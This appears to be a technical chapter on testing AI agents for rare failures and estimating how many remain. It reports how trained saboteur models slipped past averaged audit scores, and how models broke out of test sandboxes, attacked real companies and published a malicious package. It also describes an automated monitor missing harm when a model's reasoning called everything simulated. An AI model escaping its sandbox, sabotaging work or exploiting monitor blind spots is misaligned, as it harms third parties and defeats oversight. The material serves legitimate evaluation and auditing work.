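With identical judges, variety comes only from chance. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) found in *SIRAJ* that showing the tester what it has already written works better. They tested agents that use tools such as email, banking and travel booking, and divided each broad category of risk into specific outcomes. For example, "leaks private information" includes leaking a password and leaking an identity number.

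For each agent and category, GPT-5 wrote 30 test cases in three different ways. The table shows how many different planned sequences of tool calls for the agent the test cases contained.

| How the model wrote the 30 test cases | Different planned sequences | Test cases per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each one independently | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| List of outcomes first, then independent cases for each | 18.3 | 1.6 |
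| List of outcomes first, then cases written with earlier ones in view | 28.4 | 1.1 |

Nearly half of the test cases generated without guidance repeated a sequence that another had already covered, but almost none did when they were generated with the earlier cases in view. The difference mattered much less in small sets. When Zhou and colleagues cut their tests down to the size of an existing benchmark, about seven per agent and category, theirs covered an average of 6.6 different sequences, compared with 5.8 for the benchmark.

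The repetition was worse for outcomes. Thirty test cases written independently covered only 6.68 distinct outcomes on average, or one for every 4.5 cases. When Zhou and colleagues instead asked the model for a list of outcomes, the number of distinct ones easily passed 6.68 and kept growing with the length of the list, up to 15, the longest they tried. They don't claim that this growth continues indefinitely, and a list of 15 is too short to show where the model would stop producing new outcomes.

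These are counts of different tests, not of different failures. An agent may handle all 15 outcomes safely, or fail on all of them for the same reason. It may also depart from the plan. Among the compared runs in which an agent behaved unsafely, the agent carried out the whole planned sequence in 63.5%. Better variety reduces wasted episodes, which helps when each one is expensive, but it can't add kinds of test that the tester would never generate.

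Showing the tester all its earlier test cases also uses many tokens in a long search. If each case is 500 tokens long, writing 30 of them with all the earlier ones in view requires reading about 225,000 tokens, while writing 3,000 requires reading more than two billion. Zhou and colleagues limit the reading by showing the tester only the earlier cases for the same outcome.

The tester model doesn't have to be large. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on successful tests from one with 671 billion. The small model made agents fail slightly more often than the large one did, and wrote about a third as much text per starting case. It did worse than the large model only on agents whose tools were all absent from its training. Like a surrogate, a specialised tester can save computation on cases similar to its training data but be less useful on others.

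### Pooling many audits

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether language-model investigators could uncover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. A single investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early theory and kept looking for evidence to support it. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

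If the attempts were independent and a correct answer were always recognisable, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%, for four attempts and 75% for ten. So pooling many runs achieved about as much as four attempts would under those conditions. The shortfall could be because investigators built on the same model tend to pursue the same wrong theories, and because the agent that combines their reports has to pick the right one without knowing the answer.

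A separate Anthropic agent searched more broadly, holding hundreds of conversations with each model, and found seven of ten implanted behaviours. It did so by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review. Because researchers know which behaviours were implanted, they can score how many an agent finds. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, for such tests. But an agent's success at finding implanted behaviours may not predict its success at finding natural ones.

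### Failures that the audit records and nobody notices

A language model used as a judge can read thousands of transcripts overnight, but when real failures are rare, people spend much of their time checking its false alarms. In *SIRAJ*, the judge agreed with people on 94 of 100 cases. Suppose a much better judge wrongly flags only 1% of good episodes, and the agent really fails in one episode in 1,000. Among 10,000 episodes there will be about ten real failures and 100 false alarms. If a person takes ten minutes to check each of these, confirming the failures takes about 18 hours.

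Averaging the scores avoids that work but can hide the failures. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. They audited these alongside two harmless versions, using the company's internal version of Petri. At the settings Anthropic uses before a release, the audit produces about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions.

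The automated reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the judge nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the overall report omitted it and the average score barely changed. For example, if 10 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

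The search had therefore already found the failures, and two hours of reading would have been a better use of money than running another thousand episodes. The test was easier than a real audit might be, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But even the harmless versions behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to identify from their averages.

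### The price of one long episode

A session in Jung and Na's first experiment used about 43,000 tokens. An agent that works on a task for hours can use hundreds of times as many. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person would take. It used 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it took the successful run with the fewest tokens.

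AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens needed for a task rise as a power of the time a human would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. It puts a one-minute task at roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long one at millions and a week's work at billions. These figures rise faster than the exponent allows. They imply that a week's work takes a million times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but a 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so an exponent of 1 would give only 2,400 times as many. An exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours fits the exponent better. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work.

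At that rate, testing for a failure that appears only after ten hours' worth of human work requires episodes of 15 million tokens. If the failure happens in one such episode in 100, random testing needs about 1.5 billion tokens to find it once. Jung and Na's first pair cost roughly $7 per million tokens, so finding the failure at that price would cost more than $10,000. An equally common failure that appears within a 43,000-token conversation would cost about $30 to find.

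A limit on the length of each episode can prevent testers from finding the late failure. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI used in earlier cybersecurity tests, the agent never gets that far, so the failure has a probability of zero. Testers could run 10 full-length episodes or 60 short ones with the same 150 million tokens. The short ones cover more situations and may well find more failure classes, but they can't find the late failure.

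Low token limits can also make an agent look incapable of harm. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the tasks that one recent model could complete 80% of the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more from higher limits than older ones did, so a limit that was high enough last year may now cut off episodes that would have revealed harmful behavior.

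Time and access also limit how many long episodes a tester can run, regardless of budget. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers said some companies gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection that limited how many requests they could make.

### Severe failures during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases, reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

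In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same real company, whose name matched the fictional target's. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

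The first review missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, a single run from January 2026 that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

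AISI had its own incident in the same month. AISI reports that it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm from them.

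| Runs | Number of runs | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Runs per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 23,500 |
| AISI's challenge | 122 | 10 | 12 |
| Anthropic's later simulation, with Mythos 5 | 150 | 82% | 1.2 |

These rates differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, mainly because the runs gave the models very different opportunities. In most of the 141,006 runs, the model probably never had both an open connection and a task it couldn't finish by permitted means. Dividing seven by 481 million would be even less informative, since that search included training episodes and tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the models would do such things in ordinary use.

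The last row comes from a simulation that Anthropic built after the incidents. The only solution to the task lay outside the permitted systems, and an automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Once somebody had written the right scenario, it took one or two runs to reproduce a failure that had originally taken tens of thousands of runs to find.

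In every simulated run where a model did serious harm, its written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. A model that suspects a test may behave better and hide a failure, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Nobody could get hurt in the simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real situations. In the original Mythos 5 run, however, the model was wrong to think this. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from that run one at a time, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.

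Anthropic replayed the original run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger hints that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The simulation also reproduced the behaviour seen in AISI's incident. In the simulation, the two newer models decided less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were fake, which helps explain why they did serious harm less often.

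### How late the failures appeared

Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent its first 1,807 actions on the permitted target and found the real company only around action 1,816. Stopping that run at 1,000 actions would have revealed nothing wrong. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 actions but published the package only after about 1,400. A tester watching for harmful plans could have caught the problem much earlier than one watching for completed harm.

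The long history also seems to have contributed to the behaviour. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A short test that checked only the action right after the reminder would have made the model look much safer than it was a few turns later.

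Replaying a run from a saved point takes much less computation than starting over, because nobody has to run the first thousand actions again to study such failures. It can also show how lucky a single run was. In one of the incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack by itself after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. But replays start from a point already known to be interesting, so they are better for measuring known failures than for finding new ones.

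The incidents also exposed a weakness in an automated monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. By contrast, it detected the research model's harm only because that model had mentioned the harm in its reasoning. Reviewing each transcript with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases, at roughly twice the cost of judging.

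The number of new failures in these incidents depends on whether one counts runs, incidents or underlying problems. There were seven runs and four incidents, which Anthropic traces to two recurring problems: the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before and doesn't consider them a new kind of failure. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to an operational fault than a fault in the models, but it changed that view after studying the same transcripts for longer.

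Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In the earlier formula, *f* was high for Mythos 5 but *w* was zero, so more runs of the existing scenarios would not have helped. Anthropic has since added exercises of this kind and is adapting its audits to include impossible tasks, groups of agents and episodes lasting thousands of turns.

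## Estimating how many failures remain and when to stop

Testers can use the number of times each failure class has appeared so far to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a new class, and the minimum number of classes left to find. These estimates don't cover failures that the tests could never produce, such as one that needs a scenario nobody wrote.

### Failure classes as species

The method comes from the ecological model that Böhme applied to software. An ecologist who catches a species only once nearly missed it, and has probably missed others like it. Trapping 500 beetles of one species, by contrast, teaches the ecologist almost nothing about the species still missing. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species found so far hold almost all the information about those not yet found.

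Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula while breaking codes in the Second World War. Let *f*₁ be the number of singletons, the failure classes seen exactly once in *n* random tests. The tests are independent, so any of them could equally well have come last. If the last one had been a singleton, it would have been a discovery, because its class appears nowhere else in the log. The chance that the last test was a discovery is therefore about *f*₁/*n*, and the chance for the next test is almost the same:

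*U*(*n*) ≈ *f*₁/*n*

The expected number of singletons is Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing it by *n* gives *U*(*n* − 1), the slope of the discovery curve one test earlier.

In the earlier parking log, classes C and D each appeared once in 1,000 episodes, so the estimated chance that the next episode shows a new class is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. The tester should therefore expect to wait about 500 episodes for a fifth class, twice the 250 found by dividing the 1,000 episodes by the four classes.

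The statistician Anne Chao's formula for the total number of classes also uses *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice:

total ≥ classes found + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

To see where it comes from, suppose all the rare classes are equally common and each turns up λ times on average in *n* tests. The numbers of classes seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, and *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) works out to exactly the number never seen. If some rare classes are rarer than others, more of them are missing than the formula gives, which is why it is a lower bound. (It is a bound on average, so a single estimate can still come out too high.)

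### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 random tests reveal 30 failure classes, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The chance that the next test reveals a new class is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%, so the next discovery should take about 167 tests. The minimum total is 30 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 42 classes, which leaves at least 12 to find.

The standard error of the Good-Turing estimate is approximately √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, which is 0.24 percentage points here. A 95% interval runs from about 0.12% to 1.1%, so the wait could be from 90 to 830 tests.

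Ecologists also have a formula for predicting how many new classes further testing will find. If exactly 12 classes are left, another 2,000 tests should find between seven and eight of them, and finding the next one would then take about 450 more. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond this point, where the total number of tests is twice the number already run.

The number of classes seen exactly twice can distinguish agents that look alike on the discovery curve. Of the three invented agents in the earlier example, the one with 100 equally common classes and the one with power-law probabilities looked almost the same after 1,000 tests. Both would have about 37 or 38 singletons, but the first would have about 18 classes seen twice and the second only about 6. Chao's formula gives 100 classes for the first agent, which is correct, and about 170 for the second, which has infinitely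 many. Both results are valid lower bounds, but a tester who took 170 for the second agent's true total would greatly underestimate it.

### When a run finds no failures

If testing finds no failures, there are no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. Testers can use the rule of three instead. Under this rule, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* random tests without a failure. If the failure rate is *r*, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

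For 2,000 clean tests the bound is 0.15%. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 1,500 times in a million tasks. To bring the bound down to one expected failure across all *N* tasks the agent will ever have, a tester needs 3*N* clean tests.

Böhme suggests learning more from a run with no failures by classifying the passing tests too. Each distinct path that an input takes through the code can count as a species. If no input has crashed the program yet, any crash must lie on a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a crash. After a day of fuzzing the image library libjpeg-turbo, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, which puts the chance of a crash on the next input below about 8 in 10 million.

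Böhme argues that this is more accurate than rules based only on the number of clean runs, but in this example it is much less precise. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a limit of 2.4 in 100 million, about 30 times lower. The path-based limit is *f*₁/*n* and the rule of three's is 3/*n*, so counting paths gives the lower limit only when fewer than three singletons remain. The path count is more useful as a warning that the search is still reaching unfamiliar behaviour. Testers of agents could do the same by clustering passing episodes and counting the behaviours seen only once.

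### How the estimates did on real programs

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL ten times for 100 hours on each of six programs and compared early estimates of the total number of paths with later ones. The average estimate was within 10% of the reference value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows the true number of paths, so the reference value was the same formula's estimate at 100 hours. The measured error therefore had to shrink to zero by then, even if the formula was wrong throughout. A stricter test is to compare the estimate with the number of paths AFL later found. On libxml2, the formula estimated about 9,900 paths in total at 48 hours, but after 800 hours AFL had found 10,846 and was still going.

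In a separate week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, the estimated total number of paths was first too high and then too low. It was about 6,400 at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours, and AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. Böhme suggests that a researcher should probably stop at 24 hours, when AFL had found an estimated 98% of the paths. That may well be right, but AFL found about 300 more paths by the end of the week, while the estimate implied that only about 100 remained.

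Even so, the estimates were a better guide than the time since the last discovery, which on libjpeg-turbo sometimes changed by four orders of magnitude within seconds. AFL's own stopping rule ends a run after a full cycle through its inputs without a new path. It would have stopped the run on the cryptography library OpenSSL at six hours, but more than 300 new paths appeared in the next 42 hours. On the video library FFmpeg, it would have continued past 48 hours, after which only 12 more paths appeared.

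### What breaks the estimates

The formulas assume that each class's probability stays the same, but a guided search changes the probabilities as it learns. Ten minutes into one test of libjpeg-turbo, the share of program statements reached was forecast to rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3% because the fuzzer, AFL, had found inputs that reached new parts of the program.

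Guidance can also remove singletons. Suppose a fuzzer tries ten small changes to every new failure, and half of the variants fail in the same way as the original. Hardly any class stays a singleton, so *f*₁/*n* drops towards zero as if the search were nearly complete, even though the undiscovered classes are as hard to find as before.

**Counting rules.** Both formulas depend on the rarest classes, which is where grouping decisions are hardest. In the worked example, regrouping a handful of failures changes the minimum total by a factor of three:

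| Grouping rule | Classes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new class | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0.6% | 42 |
| Stricter, splits three of the pairs | 33 | 18 | 3 | 0.9% | 87 |
| Looser, merges six singletons into three pairs | 27 | 6 | 9 | 0.3% | 29 |

Ecologists also have trouble telling species apart. Böhme cites a study in which experts who were shown two pictures of bumblebees judged correctly only 60% of the time whether they were the same species.

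Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect when they measured how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few examples. In their data from wearable motion sensors, defining a situation by activity alone gave 14 situations, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer definitions and the same amount of data, about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples.

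Once developers retrain the agent to fix failures, the old failure counts no longer apply. Testers can rerun the same random test cases on the new agent and count again, but only if the developers did not train on those cases. Otherwise the agent will perform better on those cases than on new ones.

The 0.6% estimate is the chance that the next test will reveal a new class of failure, and it may not apply to real use. A class that occurs once in 2,000 tests might occur once in 20 real tasks, or never. An agent that recognises a test may also hide a class completely, and then that class won't affect the count of singletons.

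### Repairing the estimates

The simplest fix is to use different tests for finding failures and for estimating what remains. The tester searches by any method, then stops adding to the list of known failure classes and runs *m* new random tests on the unchanged agent. If *k* of them fail in a way that is not on the list, *k*/*m* estimates the chance that a random test reveals a new class, however the tester compiled the list. If *k* is zero, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3/*m* on that chance, which is 0.6% for 500 tests.

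Testers who want an estimate for the guided search itself can freeze it so that it stops adapting. Böhme notes that the formulas allow any bias in how a fuzzer picks its inputs, as long as the bias doesn't change during the run. A tester could therefore fix the fuzzer's pool of inputs and its settings, run it to generate a new batch, and count singletons in that batch alone. The result applies only to the frozen fuzzer, which might have improved if it had kept learning.

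If testers know how much more or less common each test case is in real use than in testing, they can weight the singletons to match. A singleton whose test case is five times as common in real use counts as five. The weighted total divided by *n* estimates how often real tasks will produce an undiscovered class. This works only if every real situation has some chance of appearing in the tests.

In small audits, the auditor also often picks each case after seeing the last result and stops when the evidence seems strong enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid under these conditions. An auditor who keeps checking the *p*-value will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets.

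Suppose a system is required to succeed at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of inputs, and an auditor suspects that its success rate on some group is only 70%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the system meets the requirement, the stake doesn't grow on average, whichever groups the auditor chooses, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the stake does reach 20, the auditor can stop and report that the system falls short of the requirement. When the true success rate is 70%, reaching that point takes about 20 tests.

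Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a budget set in advance, because an adaptive auditor might still find a weakness. Even after that, a pass applies only to that auditor's search method. In their simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a real weakness.

They tried the method on science questions and on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, not on agents. They also looked only for weaknesses affecting at least 5% of inputs, which are far more common than the failures that make agent testing expensive. The method can show that a failure exists, but it doesn't estimate how many there are.

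### Forecasting the worst case

For a failure too rare to appear in any test, testers can try to extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for language models. A prompt that a model refuses almost every time still has some small probability of getting a harmful answer, and this probability varies from prompt to prompt. Their method forecasts the highest probability among a large number of prompts from the highest ones in a small sample:

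1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. For each prompt, measure the probability *p* that the model gives the harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the tiny values.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of prompts that score at least as high, roughly 1 in 1,000 for the top one, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
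5. Plot the logarithm of this share against the score and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, predicts that the top of many distributions is close to straight on such a plot.
6. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore have a probability of about 1.7%, even though no prompt in the sample exceeded 0.01%.

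Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, a hundredfold extrapolation, 86% of the forecasts were within an order of magnitude of the true value. Across all their combinations of sample size and target, which extrapolated by up to 900-fold, 72% of forecasts were that accurate.

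The average error over all those combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than 3.5 on average, a factor of over 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high.

A forecast like this predicts how bad the worst case will get, not how many failure classes exist. The ten highest-scoring prompts might all use the same trick or ten different ones, and the line would look the same either way. The forecast also assumes that the sample contains the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. A kind that makes up one prompt in 5,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, but will appear about 20 times in 100,000.

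Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when that assumption fails. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. They point out that a better forecaster may not help, because if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

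They also ran what they believe is the first test of the method outside language models. Their agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and its risk score is its expected regret, which is how far its reward is expected to fall short of the best possible. They designed the task so that the sample usually lacked a rare, dangerous kind of layout. Fine-tuning the agent to make its worst failures easier to forecast cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, making the typical error nearly four times smaller. Training the agent to earn more reward helped about as much. Both approaches produce a new agent, so neither improves the forecast for the original one.

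Measuring the probabilities for realistic agents would take a long time. Jones and colleagues could mostly compute theirs directly from the model's predictions for one fixed sentence, but a long task has to be run repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each at 20 seconds per episode would take 23 days on one simulator. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples per prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Like Jones and colleagues, they studied single responses rather than agents.

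### When to stop

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certifiers publish a limit on the remaining risk in advance, so that testers stop once the estimated chance of a new vulnerability falls below it. The guarantee covers only attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

A threshold doesn't take account of what a test costs or what a failure does. A tester who can put rough prices on both can instead continue as long as the next failure class costs less to find and repair than the harm it would cause:

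*c*/*U*(*n*) + *R* < *N* × *p* × *h*

Here *c* is the cost of one test, *R* the cost of repairing a class, *N* the number of real tasks the agent will handle before its next full test, and *h* the harm from one failure. The probability *p* is how often the newly found class would have occurred. It can also be estimated from the log, as 2*f*₂/(*n* × *f*₁), which is 1 in 2,000 in the worked example.

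Suppose a test costs $2, a repair costs $300, each failure in use costs $20, and the agent will handle 100,000 tasks. A typical undiscovered class would then cause 50 failures and $1,000 of harm. After 2,000 tests, finding the next class costs about $333 and repairing it $300, so the tester should continue. After about 3,500 tests, finding the next class takes 350 tests, and the cost of finding and repairing it equals the $1,000 of harm it would cause. By then the tester should have found about six more classes, and at least six would remain that aren't worth looking for at these prices.

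The rule assumes that test cases resemble real tasks and that a repair removes one class without adding others. It also needs an accurate figure for harm, which may differ enormously between classes. Pal and colleagues allow for this by weighting each situation by its consequences. Testers can do the same with singletons by adding up the harm of each class seen once and dividing by *n*. If the 12 singletons each cause $20 of harm, undiscovered classes should cost about 12 cents per task. If one of the 12 causes $100,000 of harm, the estimate rises to about $50 per task. A severe failure seen only once is therefore a strong reason to keep testing, even though an estimate based on one event is very uncertain.

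If no severe failure has appeared, the tester can only use the rule of three to bound the failure rate. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in ten million tasks would require 30 million clean tests. Random testing on that scale isn't realistic, so the tester needs a graded score that can show near misses, or a limit on what the agent is allowed to do.

### Extra fuzzing sessions as a measured example

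*Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) gives data on what stopping early saves and misses. The researchers studied 15 software projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests every day. They used a model to predict on which days developers had introduced a vulnerability, then applied several rules for how many extra fuzzing sessions to add, where one session is a normal day's fuzzing. They simulated the results for 968 known vulnerabilities. The last column, calculated from their totals, compares each rule with the one above it.

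| Rule for extra sessions | Sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per vulnerability | Sessions per additional vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the size of the code change | 11,084 | 121 | 92 | 92 |
| Median number needed in other projects | 35,925 | 209 | 172 | 282 |
| Random number from the middle half of past cases | 188,985 | 278 | 680 | 2,218 |

Kato and colleagues call the first rule the most cost-efficient, and it did use the fewest sessions per vulnerability found, but it found only 121 of the 968 vulnerabilities. When to stop depends on how many sessions another early find is worth. If it is worth 500, the median rule is the better choice, because its 88 additional finds took an average of 282 sessions each. The random rule makes sense only if a vulnerability is worth more than about 2,200 sessions.

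A fourth rule used all 88 of the model's inputs to set the number of sessions. It took 18,861 sessions to find 107 vulnerabilities, while the simple regression found more with 11,084, so the fourth rule would be a poor choice whatever a session costs.

The simulation assumes that a vulnerability that took 30 days to find would have taken 30 extra sessions, and that those sessions would have found nothing else. Real savings could be larger or smaller. Kato and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Green Fuzzing, that stops 24-hour runs 6 to 12 hours early and misses fewer than 0.5 bugs on average. Running to the end would therefore have taken more than 12 hours per additional bug.

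### When to switch methods

A high marginal cost may only mean that the current method can't find the remaining failures, so it is worth spending a small part of the budget on a different method before stopping. The comparison should use one shared list of known failures, count only failure classes not already on it, and measure cost in the same unit for both methods. The tester switches if the new method's expected cost per new class is lower than the current method's.

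Small trials can easily mislead. Suppose a guided search has found nothing new in 600 tests, and a trial of 300 random tests then finds two new classes of failure, or one per 150 tests. With only two finds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 40 to one per 1,200. Fixing the length of the trial in advance at least prevents the tester from stopping on a lucky find. Continuing to split the test budget between guided and random search for a while is safer than abandoning either.

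Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts could guide this choice. A tester could have one language model write many prompts, or pay 10 to 100 times as much per prompt for a stronger model and get proportionally fewer. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts by each model, they forecast which would produce the single most dangerous prompt for the same total cost. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. In one case the cheaper model was the better choice even though the stronger model's prompts were more dangerous and improved faster with more prompts. The forecasts covered only the most dangerous prompt, so a tester looking for new failure classes would still have to compare how many each model finds.
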